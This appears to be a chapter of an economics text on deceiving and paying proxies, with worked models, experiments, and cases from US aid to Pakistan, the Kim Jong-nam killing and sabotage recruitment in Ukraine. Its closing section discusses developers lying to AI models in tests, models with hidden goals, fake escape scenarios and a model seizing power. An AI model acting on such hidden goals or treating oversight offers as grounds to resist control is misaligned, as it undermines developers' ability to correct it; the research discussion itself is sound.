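A rival can make a proxy more expensive without paying him. Suppose a rival would lose 20 if the principal succeeded. The proxy's effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, so the rival will pay him up to 10 to do nothing. To outbid the rival, the principal has to make effort worth 30 to the proxy instead of 20. This raises his bonus from 40 to 60 and leaves her with an expected 0.8 × 40 = 32. She would do better to act directly, as she would whenever the rival stood to lose more than 10.

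Andrea Prat and Aldo Rustichini (2003) studied the general case, in which several principals each offer several agents money for particular actions. They found a kind of inefficiency that doesn't arise when there is only one principal or only one agent. *Competing mechanisms in games played through agents* extends their model by letting each principal base an agent's pay on what all the agents report. Principals can then ask the agents which principal has departed from the expected offers. In a laboratory experiment, agents answered truthfully most of the time, although they could have gained by agreeing on a false answer.

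The competition can also be secret. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a double agent whom two rival intelligence agencies can both coerce. An agency learns about his loyalty from how hard he works and can trace some of what he does, so using him gradually exposes him. In the model, how long he lasts falls exponentially with the number of rival agencies.

### The United States and Pakistan

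American aid to Pakistan offers a test of these ideas because Washington wanted help in Afghanistan during two separate periods. By Powell's figures, aid had fallen to 141 million dollars in 1979 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, it grew to almost 1.3 billion in 1988. The United States suspended it in October 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and by 1992 aid was under 35 million. After the attacks of September 2001, it averaged more than 2.3 billion a year for the rest of the decade.

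In the 1980s Pakistan was the intermediary between the United States and the Afghan resistance. It insisted on distributing American aid itself, and its intelligence service sent most of the aid to the fundamentalist groups it preferred. The resistance still fought effectively, because Pakistan wanted the Soviet army out as much as the United States did.

The timing of the payments fits Powell's model better than a system of rewards and punishments. A principal who uses aid to encourage effort should cut it after failures and continue it after successes, but the United States made its deepest cut after the joint effort had succeeded. The stated reason was Pakistan's nuclear programme, but American officials had known about it throughout the war and acted once they no longer needed Pakistan.

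After 2001 the United States wanted Pakistan to turn against the Afghan Taliban, but it got little for its money. Ryan Crocker, a former American ambassador to Pakistan and Afghanistan, said the Pakistani view was to take whatever aid was on offer but expect the Americans to leave. Pakistan would then face the Taliban alone, having made an enemy of them for America's benefit. This is almost exactly Powell's mechanism, including the way payments continued while the problem persisted.

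The case doesn't rule out simpler explanations. American officials worried in 2008 that as much as 70 per cent of the aid had been misspent, so poor monitoring may explain some of the weak effort. Pakistan may also have valued its influence over the Taliban more than anything Washington would have offered, in which case even a trustworthy promise would have failed. A binding American commitment to stay would have helped to show whether Pakistan mainly feared abandonment, because if so it should have done more. Without that commitment, Pakistan remembered 1990 and had good reason to hold back.

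## Lying to a proxy about its task

A principal can sometimes pay a proxy less by misleading him about the job. For example, a driver who thinks his cargo is flour will ask a haulier for less than one who knows it is explosive. How much the haulier saves depends on what the driver believes, and a driver who knows why a haulier might lie has reason to doubt most of what he is told.

### Lying, deception and damage

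People often call any attempt to fool somebody a lie. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) uses separate terms for what a speaker says, what the listener comes to believe and what the listener loses as a result.

A *lie* is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. If the haulier knows that the cargo is explosive, "it's flour" is a lie however the driver interprets it. "It's a powder" is true but omits that the powder is explosive.

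*Deception* depends on the listener's beliefs. A message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent a different one that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Formally, let μ(· | *m*) be the probabilities the listener assigns to the various possibilities after message *m*, and let θ be the truth. Then *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n* after which the listener would think θ possible, and

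μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that rules θ out. In other words, his beliefs after *m* are his beliefs after *n* diluted with error. With only two possibilities, flour and explosives, the test is whether another message would have made the driver think the true one more likely.

A message does *damage* if a different one would have led the listener to a decision that was better for him.

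A lie need not deceive anyone. If hauliers call every cargo flour and drivers ignore the word, the claim doesn't change what the drivers believe. Sobel gives the example of "puffery", sellers' inflated claims that buyers may discount completely. No one can deceive a listener who ignores all messages, even if his beliefs are wrong, because no other message would have improved them. A speaker can also deceive without lying, by leaving something out.

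Some philosophers count a false statement as a lie only if the speaker means to deceive. When the linguists Coleman and Kay asked people to judge lying in eight short stories, the answers depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement was false. The US Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer, so its test includes what Sobel calls damage. A driver who would have knowingly carried the explosives for the same pay has still been lied to, but he may have no complaint under a test like the Commission's.

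### What a principal can lie about

| Subject of the lie | Example | What the principal gains |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose | A researcher tracing paintings for a thief thinks he is working for a museum | He doesn't refuse, or charge extra, on grounds of conscience |
| Who the principal is | A clerk hands papers to a foreign agent who claims to work for the clerk's own government | He helps someone he would have turned away |
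| The risk | A driver thinks explosives are flour | He doesn't ask for danger money |
| The reward | A salesman hears that most people earn the bonus, when few do | He works harder for the same promise |
| Other proxies | A worker hears that a colleague has nearly caught up with him | He works harder to stay ahead |

Lies about the purpose, the principal or the risk mostly affect the participation constraint. They get a proxy to accept a job he would otherwise refuse or charge more for. Lies about the reward or about other proxies can also affect the incentive constraint.

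Suppose the principal in the numerical example tells the proxy that his effort will raise the chance of success to 0.9, when it will really raise it to 0.8. He then thinks a bonus of about 33 is enough to make effort worthwhile. She keeps about 53 on average instead of 48. He gets about 7 on average, less than the 10 he would get by accepting the job and doing nothing. If no court will enforce the bonus, she can also promise him 40 and pay him nothing. She then keeps 80 on average, and he loses the 20 that his effort cost him.

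### A task with a hidden harm

Now suppose that 60 per cent of tasks carry a hidden harm of 30 to any proxy who accepts, whether or not he makes an effort. Only the principal knows which tasks these are. She avoids the harm if she acts directly, because her cost of 60 includes the necessary precautions.

A proxy who believes the principal when she says "it's safe" will work for the usual bonus of 40. She expects a payoff of 48. He expects 12, but if the task is harmful he gets 12 − 30 = −18. Compared with her acting directly, she gains 8 and he loses 18, so their combined payoff falls from 40 to 30.

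If she admits the harm, the bonus has to cover it as well as his effort:

0.8 × *w* ≥ 20 + 30, which means *w* ≥ 62.5.

That leaves her with 0.8 × 37.5 = 30, so an honest principal with a harmful task does the job herself. The lie therefore moves money from the proxy to the principal and also leads the proxy to do a job he wouldn't be doing if both of them knew the facts.

### When the proxy has doubts

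A principal whose task is safe will say so, and one whose task is harmful will say the same. A proxy who understands this learns nothing from the word "safe" and has to rely on what he knows about tasks in general. Let *q* be his suspicion, the probability he assigns to the hidden harm. He accepts a bonus of *w* if

0.8 × *w* − 20 − 30*q* ≥ 0.

At a bonus of 40, this holds as long as *q* is no more than 0.4. In that range, his rent of 12 covers the expected harm, so his suspicion costs the principal nothing. Above 0.4, she has to offer a bonus of (20 + 30*q*)/0.8, which leaves her with 60 − 30*q*.

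| Suspicion *q* | Bonus needed | Principal gets | Proxy gets if the task is safe | Proxy gets if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 40 | 48 | 12 | −18 |
| 0.6 | 47.5 | 42 | 18 | −12 |
| 2/3 | 50 | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the proxy knows that 60 per cent of tasks are harmful, his suspicion is 0.6, and every principal has to offer 47.5. Because other principals lie, a principal with a safe task gets 42 instead of the 48 she would get if he could trust her. A liar gets only 2 more than she would by acting directly. If more than two thirds of tasks were harmful, nobody would use a proxy, even for safe tasks, where using one would produce 60 for the principal and proxy together and acting directly produces 40.

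Principals as a group would be better off if they couldn't lie. Those with safe tasks would get 48, while the others would act directly and get 40, for an average of 43.2 instead of 42. The proxy would gain too, averaging 4.8 instead of nothing.

When the proxy's suspicion is 0.6, he is right about the odds, but the principal can still deceive him. If she had admitted that the task was harmful and he had believed her, he would have refused the task. Saying "safe" leaves his suspicion at 0.6 instead of raising it to 1, so he accepts and loses 12. By Sobel's definitions, her statement is a lie, deceptive and damaging, even though it makes him no more confident that the task is safe.

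The calculation changes if some proxies believe her. Suppose she can make only one offer, but can still act directly if the proxy refuses. An offer of 40 brings her 48 from a credulous proxy and 40 otherwise. On average, this is better than the certain 42 from a bonus of 47.5 if more than a quarter of proxies are credulous. Sobel describes a similar model by the economist Vincent Crawford, in which a player announces what he will do in a game of pure conflict. Fully rational opponents would ignore the announcement, but because some opponents take it literally, he can gain by lying.

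A proxy may also be able to investigate before he accepts. At a bonus of 47.5, this is worth up to 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 to him, because he can take the safe tasks and refuse the rest. But if every proxy investigated, principals with harmful tasks would stop lying, and proxies would then have no reason to investigate. In a model by Kristóf Madarász that Sobel also describes, some people with bad news lie, and listeners check if checking is easy enough for them. Madarász then considers listeners who wrongly assume that the speaker may know how hard it is for them to check. A listener who finds checking fairly easy checks too little, because he thinks the speaker won't dare to lie to him. A listener who finds it very hard becomes too suspicious.

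### A promise that a liar won't copy

A principal with a safe task can't prove that it is safe by offering a larger bonus, because a liar can offer the same bonus at the same cost. She needs an offer that would cost a liar more. Suppose she offers the usual bonus of 40 and promises the proxy another 30 if the harm occurs. He accepts because he no longer has to care whether she is telling the truth. The harm never occurs, so she never pays the 30 and keeps 48. A principal with a harmful task who copied the offer would have to pay the 30 and would keep only 18, so she does better to act directly and get 40.

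The promise works only if the proxy can show that he was harmed and that the task caused it, and can then find the principal and make her pay. An illness that appears twenty years later meets few of these conditions, and if the harm kills him, the claim falls to his family. A principal who is hiding her identity can't offer a credible guarantee without revealing it.

Enforcement needn't be perfect. If the proxy has a probability *p* of collecting, a liar who copies the promise gets 48 − 30*p*, which is less than 40 when *p* is above about 0.27. A proxy who knows this can trust the promise even if he would probably fail to collect. Below 0.27, a liar gains by making the promise too, so it is no longer evidence of honesty.

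False claims also reduce what the principal gains from the promise. If she pays for an injury with some other cause in one safe task out of ten, the promise costs her 3 and leaves her with 45. At one in five, she is left with 42, the same as if she had made no promise. A proxy with full cover may also take less care to avoid injury, like the insured driver.

### What the terms of an offer reveal

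In the hidden-harm example, both kinds of principal make the same offer, so the proxy learns nothing from it. But a principal's private information often affects which terms she prefers. As Myerson (1983) explains in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, to keep her secret she must choose the terms she would have chosen whatever she knew, which may not be the terms she now wants.

The effect of secrecy depends on whether the secret matters to the proxy. Sometimes it affects only the principal, as when a government privately knows how much it values the goods it is ordering. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, found that such a principal almost always does strictly better than she would if the proxy knew her information. A proxy who doesn't know which kind of principal he is facing only needs terms that are acceptable on average.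 One kind can offer him slightly less than he would accept if he knew her kind, as long as another offers him enough extra to compensate.

Economists call it "common values" when the principal's hidden information affects the proxy directly, as a hidden harm does. In *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, Maskin and Tirole (1992) consider terms that the agent would accept whatever he believed about the principal. They show that every equilibrium gives each kind of principal at least as much as she could get from the best such terms, and that there may be many equilibria.

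Without a guarantee, both kinds of principal in the example can be sure only of the 40 they get by acting directly. If proxies take any offer as a bad sign and insist on 62.5, every principal acts directly. If proxies accept 47.5, every principal delegates and gets 42. Both outcomes are equilibria, so safe tasks may go undelegated simply because proxies distrust offers. With the guarantee, a principal with a safe task can be sure of 48 whatever proxies think. The general theory is less settled than the example, since *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values* (Dosis, 2016) reaches results that differ significantly from those of 1992.

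Knowing more can even hurt the principal. Silvers (2006), in *The Value of Information in an Agency Model with Moral Hazard*, studies a principal who has private information about how closely results reflect effort. If she gets this information before she offers a contract, she may be worse off when it is more precise. A franchiser entering a new market may therefore do better to sign up her franchisees before studying the market. If she already has the information, she may gain by sharing it with them.

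Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, distinguish three effects of offering an agent a larger reward. The reward costs the principal more, makes the agent more willing to do the job as he sees it, and changes how he sees the job. Ordinary agency theory covers the first two. The third arises because the agent asks himself why the principal is offering so much, which can make the job look worse to him.

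They show that an agent learns nothing from the principal's best terms if her information affects only his payoff and he has no information of his own. The hidden-harm example meets both conditions, so every principal offers 47.5. The result changes if the agent may have had a warning. Suppose that half of the proxies who look at a harmful task notice something wrong, that no one notices anything wrong with a safe task, and that the principal can't do the job herself. If she offers 40 for a harmful task, she can hire at most the half who noticed nothing, and her expected payoff is no more than 24. If she offers 62.5, every proxy accepts and her expected payoff is 30. There is then an equilibrium in which principals with harmful tasks offer 62.5 and those with safe tasks offer 40, so a proxy can tell from the low pay that the job is safe.

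Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey of Swiss cantons where the government was considering a site for nuclear waste. The share of citizens who supported a site in their community fell by half when the survey mentioned public compensation. Some of them may have taken the money as a sign of danger, as the theory suggests, while others may have been willing to do a civic duty but not to sell their consent. The survey result alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

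Generous terms can also be good news for the proxy. If an employer profits more from giving freedom to able workers than to weak ones, a worker who gets more freedom can infer that his employer thinks he is able. Whether a reward will backfire therefore depends partly on what the principal knows that the proxy doesn't, and on whether she would offer more or less if that information were bad news for the proxy.

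### An experiment with dishonest feedback

Ederer and Fehr (2007), in *Deception and Incentives*, tested what happens when principals can lie to motivate agents. Two agents compete over two stages for a prize of 300 points, and the loser gets 100. Each chooses his effort, luck raises or lowers his output, and the higher total wins. In the second stage, effort is most worthwhile if the two are close. In the model, both should choose an effort of 44 if they are level, 39 if one leads by 20 and 27 if one leads by 40. A principal who profits from their output therefore wants both to think the contest is close.

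The 192 participants were science students in Zurich, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. In one version, the agents heard nothing between the stages. In another, a computer told them the true gap. In a third, a principal saw the gap and sent each agent a private message, which could report any gap she liked. The agents knew that she had no control over who won and that she earned more when they worked harder, so in theory they should have behaved as if they had heard nothing.

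When the computer reported the gap, agents behaved much as the model predicts, and each extra point in the gap reduced their second-stage effort by about 0.4. The principals mostly understated the gap. On average, the true gap was about twice what they reported, and 38 per cent of their reports put it at 3 points or less. Each point of understatement earned a principal about 2.5 points.

Some principals told the truth, however, especially when lying would have gained them little. The principals' reports explained almost a quarter of the variation in the true gap, so agents had good reason not to ignore them. Agents discounted the reports instead, putting in about 6 points less effort than when the computer reported the same gap.

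The agents' effort also fell over time. In the last three rounds, first-stage effort was almost 25 per cent lower when principals reported the gap than in the other two versions, and second-stage effort was significantly lower too. Agents never learned for certain that a principal had lied, but many became suspicious when told that the gap was very small. Each report of a very small gap in earlier rounds reduced an agent's effort by about a point in each stage. Such reports had no such effect when they came from the computer.

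Suspicion explains why effort fell in the second stage, since an agent who thinks he is further ahead or behind than the principal says has less reason to try. It doesn't explain the fall in the first stage, where effort should be worth the same whatever the principal says later. Ederer and Fehr suggest that agents disliked the prospect of being lied to and held back in response. If so, the hidden-harm example understates the disadvantages of lying, because it assumes that a suspicious proxy only wants more money.

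As in that example, each liar gained but made agents less willing to believe anyone. Ederer and Fehr conclude that an organisation may do better to give no feedback than to allow dishonest feedback. Their evidence supports this for settings like their experiment, where principals had to say something and couldn't build a reputation. It doesn't show that no feedback is better than honest feedback, because they chose the cost of effort so that agents would be expected to try slightly harder with no feedback than with true feedback. A different cost could reverse this.

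### Lies about other proxies

The principals in this experiment lied mainly about the agent's rival. When they told an agent his own output, 90 per cent of their reports were true, since lying about it would have done little to make him work harder. A principal who deals with each proxy in private has many chances to lie in this way, because no proxy can check what she says about the others.

Suppose two couriers bid for a job that one would do for 20 and the other for 35. The principal promises to hire the lower bidder and pay him the other's bid, so neither has a reason to exaggerate. The cheaper courier bids 20 and should get 35. But if the bids are secret, the principal can tell him that his rival bid 22 and pay him that, and couriers who expect this will stop bidding honestly.

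Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, ask which auctions give an auctioneer no reason to tell such lies. They study sales, but the reasoning also applies to hiring. If the principal pays the winning courier the price he asked, she gains nothing by lying, but each courier has to guess how far he can exaggerate his costs. She can also use an open auction, in which she keeps lowering the price until only one courier remains. If she then pretends that a rival is still bidding and lowers the price further, the last courier may leave.

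Dequiedt and Martimort (2015), in *Vertical Contracting with Informational Opportunism*, consider a manufacturer whose retailers privately know their own costs. If these costs tend to rise and fall together, she can compare one retailer's claim with another's, which should make it hard for either to earn a rent by exaggerating. But if she contracts with each retailer privately, she can lie to one about what the other reported. The contracts then have to remove her incentive to lie, which limits how far she can use one retailer's information against another and lets the retailers keep some of their rents.

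### A false goal and a free hand

The figures for the hidden harm assume that a deceived proxy does the job as well as an informed one. A driver who thinks he is carrying flour may take a bumpy short cut or smoke in the cab. He still accepts a bonus of 40, because he thinks his chance of success is 0.8, and the principal still keeps 60 from each success. But if his ignorance lowers the real chance below two thirds, she gets less than 40 on average and would have done better to act directly.

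A lie about the goal can do more harm than this, because the proxy will use his judgement to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a principal sends a courier as a decoy, hoping the people watching her house will follow him. She tells him his parcel is precious and must arrive safely. Only he can see how many people are watching. The more watchers he sees, the more carefully he hides, even though she wants him to be more conspicuous.

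Let *s* be the number of watchers on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She wants him to choose a conspicuousness of *s*, but he chooses 1 − *s*. If her loss is the square of the difference, as it was for the factory, she loses 0.333 on average. If she had ordered him to choose 0.5 whatever he saw, she would have lost only 0.083 on average. With an informed courier who shared her goal, she would have lost nothing.

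More generally, suppose his false goal leads him to choose 0.5 + *b*(*s* − 0.5), where *b* measures how he responds to what he sees. Her average loss is then

(1 − *b*)² / 12.

With *b* = 1, the courier responds exactly as she would want. With *b* = 0 he ignores what he sees, and with *b* = −1 he does the opposite of what she wants. Giving him discretion is better for her than a fixed order only if *b* is between 0 and 2. If *b* is negative, she would do better with a courier who notices less.

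A lie does less damage if it shifts his target without reversing his response. If it always makes him 0.2 more conspicuous than she would like, he is like the manager who always wanted a larger factory, and she loses only 0.04.

A principal who has given a proxy a false goal therefore has reason to give him less discretion, but she may have hired him for his judgement. She can't easily correct the problem with pay either. If she offers the courier a bonus for every person who follows him, he will soon realise he is a decoy.

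## What happens when a deceived proxy finds out

A courier who realises he is a decoy can't take back the help he has already given. His discovery doesn't harm his principal if she will never need another courier. But if she needs one later, he and anyone he warns may turn down the job or charge more for it, and that prospect may be enough to deter her from deceiving him in the first place.

### When honesty pays

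Suppose the principal in the hidden-harm example has a new task every period, and proxies believe her until somebody catches her lying. An honest principal, who uses proxies only for safe tasks, averages

0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 40 = 43.2.

When a harmful task comes up, she can gain 8 by calling it safe. But the proxy suffers the harm and tells the others. If they all refuse her offers from then on, she has to do every task herself and gets 40 a period, 3.2 less than her honest average. With a discount factor of δ, losing 3.2 in every later period costs her 3.2 × δ/(1 − δ) in today's terms. She therefore stays honest if

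3.2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means δ ≥ 8/(8 + 3.2), or about 0.71.

Proxies may not keep up such a severe punishment. A bonus of 47.5 covers the average harm, so someone who needs the work may take it even from a known liar. If proxies merely stop believing her and demand this bonus, she gets 42 a period, only 1.2 less than her honest average, so the threshold rises to 8/(8 + 1.2), or about 0.87.

Some lies also go unnoticed, for instance when an illness has several possible causes. If half of them are discovered and refusal follows, a lie lowers her payoff by an average of 1.6 in each later period, and the threshold is 8/(8 + 1.6), or about 0.83.

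| What proxies do after discovering a lie | Chance of discovery | Expected loss per later period | Lowest δ that keeps her honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 1 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| Refuse every offer | 1/2 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Charge 47.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Charge 47.5 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.93 |

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another task. For a principal who doesn't mind waiting, 0.71 means she expects 2.5 more tasks after this one, and 0.87 means almost 7.

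These thresholds depend most on the assumption that the next proxy knows what happened to the last one. If only the deceived proxy knows, and the principal can hire another on the same terms, the principal loses no future payoffs by deceiving, so even a very patient principal has no incentive to stay honest.

Whether she lies also depends on how much she would gain. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent refusal would cost her 28.8, which is enough to deter a lie that gains her 8 but not one that gains her 50. Her honesty in small jobs is therefore weak evidence that she will be honest in an unusually valuable one. The refusal needn't be permanent to deter the smaller lie. Three periods would cost her 7.8, slightly less than she gains by lying, but four would cost her 9.9.

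The restraint weakens quickly as discovery takes longer, because a principal who expects exposure has no reason to be honest in the meantime. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and proxies start refusing her offers four periods after her first lie. She would gain 19.7 and lose 21.0 by lying about every harmful task until then, so she doesn't start. If they take five periods, she would gain 22.9 and lose 18.9, so she lies.

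An enforceable guarantee against the harm also weakens the restraint, because a known liar could offer one and still get 48 for safe tasks. Proxies who know this should ask for the guarantee from the start.

### When the principal has little to lose

A principal who uses each proxy only once can still suffer for a lie if proxies talk to each other. If they can't, or if she hides her identity and starts again under another name, new proxies won't know her record. And if she lies about a deadly risk, the one person who could expose her may be killed by it, so reputation can protect proxies least when their lives are at risk.

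### What a proxy can do about it

Suppose the proxy in the example learns of the harm after accepting, but in time to avoid it by walking away. He would lose by continuing on the agreed terms, so he stops. He could instead ask for a bonus that covers the harm, but the principal will prefer to do the job herself if she still has time. If she doesn't, she would rather pay up to 100 than let the task fail. His bargaining position is therefore best when he finds out too late for her to do the job herself, but before the harm is done.

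Once the harm is done, he can no longer avoid it by stopping. A bonus of 40 still just covers his effort, but only if he is certain that she will pay. He has caught her in one lie, and even a slight doubt about the money now makes the effort not worthwhile. He may pretend to carry on. According to *TAJNI RAT RUSIJE U EVROPI*, a story in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, a man whom police arrested in Poland before a planned arson attack told investigators that he had changed his mind and had meant to send his handler a photograph of a different building that had already burned. This is only his own account, and he was carrying firelighters and paraffin.

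He can also defect to a rival, who previously had to outbid the principal but may now get his help for free. Or he can disclose what he knows, which turns one person's discovery into the general refusal in the calculation. But a warning mostly benefits strangers, and he may incriminate himself by giving it. Proxies will therefore tend to disclose less than would be good for them as a group.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

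Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, died in February 2017 after two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a show.

Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, told police that a Korean man she knew as Mr. Y had recruited her in a Hanoi bar. According to her lawyer's account in court, reported in *Kim murder suspect thought face-smearing was prank* (Ng, 2018), she had earned 100 dollars for a prank at Hanoi airport on 2 February and had used baby cream in a similar one in Kuala Lumpur two days before Kim Jong Nam was killed. On the day of the killing, the lawyer said, Mr. Y put an oily liquid on her hands, told her to leave immediately after the prank and said the video would go on YouTube. The lawyer for the other woman, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia, told the court that she had acted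 in paid pranks at hotels, shopping malls and the airport only weeks earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks*. She thought she was working for a Japanese show.

If these accounts are true, the recruiters made the final lie believable by first staging harmless pranks and paying the women as promised. That record would have protected the women only if the recruiters had wanted to use them again. Huong learned the truth from the police within days, but this did little to hurt the people who had lied to her. By then she could no longer reach Mr. Y, whom the court identified as one of four North Korean suspects who had fled Malaysia.

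Prosecutors argued that both women knew they were handling poison, citing security videos that showed them holding their hands away from their bodies as they hurried to wash. Huong said the liquid was smelly and uncomfortable. The best evidence for her account is that two days later, expecting to film another prank, she went back to the airport, where police arrested her. The chief investigator rejected the claim that Mr. Y had tricked her, but agreed that she could have fled and thrown away her clothes.

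The courts never settled what the women knew. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in 2019, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Indonesian woman freed 2 years after killing* reports. Huong then pleaded guilty to causing hurt by dangerous weapons and was sentenced to three years and four months, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019).

### Couriers and saboteurs

Recruiters for sabotage in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe have also used people who didn't know what they were carrying. Ukraine and several other European governments blame Russian intelligence, but Russia denies it and accuses Ukraine of using the same methods. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* could not independently confirm that the Russian state was responsible.

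Western officials call many of these recruits "disposable". Russia turned to them after European countries expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. They are cheap but less competent, and more of their plots have failed than succeeded. Babel's *FT*, another summary of the investigation, describes several layers of intermediaries that let Russian intelligence deny involvement. Some Ukrainian refugees reportedly don't realise they are working for Moscow.

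One teenage girl's account shows how a false purpose can overcome a refusal. In *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, she says a recruiter on Telegram first offered her money for arson. When she refused, he asked her to help catch a corrupt police officer instead. She set up a phone camera near a police station and left a package in a bin. She thought the package held a listening device, but it was a bomb.

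Vika, an 18-year-old in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv, seems to have worked out the truth during the job. A man calling himself Danylo offered her 2,500 dollars to take a package to a police station. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the shadow war between Russia and Ukraine that exploits teens* (2026) describes how she decided not to ask what was inside, then had second thoughts and texted her boyfriend that she had almost made a fatal mistake. Danylo threatened her and later raised his offer to 3,000 dollars. She continued, and taped a phone to a fuse as he instructed. When security agents stopped her near the police station, she told them she might be carrying an explosive. She now faces up to ten years in prison, though the prosecutor has offered to seek less if she cooperates.

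Vika had the same options as any deceived proxy, but Danylo had made most of them worse. An agent of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, explained that handlers often start with harmless errands and move towards violence later, when they can threaten to expose a recruit who wants to stop. Lighter sentences for recruits who cooperate weaken this threat, because recruits then face less punishment if they come forward.

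In another Mykolaiv case, a 42-year-old woman thought she was delivering a bag of money. The SBU says that the Russians detonated the bomb in her bag by phone as she approached a group of soldiers, and that they had planned her death to remove a witness. The SBU is a party to the war, and its claim about the motive is hard to check.

A lack of knowledge can be a defence. In August 2026 a German court convicted one Ukrainian man for helping to send parcels with GPS trackers to Ukraine, an operation it described as reconnaissance for future sabotage. It acquitted two others because there wasn't enough evidence that they had knowingly taken part (Blasshofer and Reichert, Reuters). Splitting up a job also keeps each recruit from seeing all of it. Euronews (2026) reports that the suspects or their handlers divided up the tasks in an earlier plot, which involved parcels that caught fire in 2024.

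Some recruiters seem to care about a reputation for paying. One told an undercover BBC reporter, "Finding a reliable person is far more difficult than parting with money," and claimed to pay exactly what he promised. But a 17-year-old who burned a van for another recruiter got about $100 of the promised $1,500 and was told he would get the rest if he planted a bomb.

Since recruits can't easily warn each other, the SBU has tried to warn them by telling the public that anyone who offers them a "simple delivery" to a police station or an enlistment office is trying to kill them. In the hidden-harm example, this would raise every proxy's suspicion towards 1, and no principal would find it worth hiring one. But Vika hadn't seen the campaign. The SBU counted about 800 Russian-linked sabotage operations in 2025, more than half of its total for two years. These figures are unverified and may partly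 reflect better policing, but there is no sign in them that mistreating recruits has made new ones hard to find.

### Honesty toward AI systems

AI developers often give their models false information to test them. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that this could make later honest offers hard to believe. If a future model's goals differed from its developer's, the developer might offer it computing time, or money for a cause it favours, in return for evidence about those goals. The model could reasonably suspect that the offer was another test, and that it would give up the evidence and get nothing in return. It couldn't easily check, because the developer controls much of what it sees and remembers.

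A developer deals with its models repeatedly, so it should have good reason to protect its reputation. That reason is weaker if the models rarely discover lies. If a model discovers only one lie in twenty, the threshold for honesty in the example rises to 8/(8 + 0.16), or about 0.98, even if every discovery leads to refusal.

Finnveden proposes three policies, which a developer could combine. One is never to deceive models about deals or run experiments that closely imitate a sincere offer. He thinks a past experiment with "sleeper agents" (models trained to hide unwanted behaviour) broke this rule because the researchers didn't follow through when the model confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered a model a deal in return for revealing its disagreement with its training. He kept the main promises, but the prompt contained false statements about the setting.

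Another policy is for the developer to choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. The developer would filter the string out of messages from ordinary users, who might otherwise use it to impersonate the developer. The remaining policy is to compensate models harmed by helping, especially if somebody deceived them. This resembles the guarantee in the hidden-harm example, except that no court would enforce it.

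Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Only designated staff could use the honesty markers. An officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report, and the company would protect whistleblowers. It would also keep the weights of every deployed model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it could pay compensation later. Future models might read about this in their training data and judge that so much public discussion would be hard to fake. Forethought presents the draft as a rough starting point, and it makes no firm promise of compensation.

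A company could make the same offer without meaning to honour it and get the same help without paying. A model clever enough to be worth bargaining with would see this. A repeated game discourages such false offers only if the company expects to need the model's trust again and is likely to be caught. Publishing records makes getting caught more likely, but nothing in the policies makes the company expect to need that trust again, so they are least convincing for a single, decisive bargain. Redwood Research concedes a related limit in its essay, that no company could adequately compensate a model for giving up a very good chance of seizing power.

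The rules also have practical drawbacks. It is hard to say which experiments resemble a deal too closely. A model that constantly has the honesty policy in mind may mention it to customers for no reason, or realise that a test isn't real. Forethought also doesn't settle how to handle beliefs that researchers insert directly into a model rather than state in words, since the model may not be able to question them in the usual way.

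The most consequential objection is that safety testing needs false scenarios, such as a fake opportunity to escape control. Finnveden would still allow these scenarios because they differ enough from honest negotiations. He also thinks developers could keep most of the tests' value without strictly deceiving models, by telling them that some of what they have seen is false without saying which parts.

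## Telling a proxy less without lying to it

Finnveden's suggestion for testing models involves withholding information without lying. A principal with a risky task can similarly tell the proxy what to do and keep her reasons to herself, as long as he has good grounds for doing the task.

### Instructions worth obeying

Suppose the haulier never describes a cargo and only tells the driver "take it" or "leave it". The driver still learns something if she says "take it" more often for flour than for explosives. The *obedience constraint* requires that following each instruction be the proxy's best choice, given everything that instruction implies about the facts. A driver who would gain on average by following all the haulier's instructions will therefore still disobey "take it" if he infers from it that the cargo is too likely to be explosives.

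Formally, let μ(θ) be the probability that the facts are θ, π(*a* | θ) the probability that the principal then gives instruction *a*, and *v*(*a*, θ) the proxy's payoff from following it. For every instruction *a* and every alternative *b*, the sum over all possible facts of

μ(θ) × π(*a* | θ) × [*v*(*a*, θ) − *v*(*b*, θ)]

must be at least zero. In other words, what he gains by obeying in some cases must make up for what he loses in others, with each case weighted by how often it leads to that instruction.

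In *Multistage Games with Communication*, Myerson (1986) studied games in which players communicate through a central mediator. In a *communication equilibrium*, no player expects to gain by misreporting what he knows or by disobeying the mediator. A principal who learns the facts and then tells her proxies what to do is in the mediator's position.

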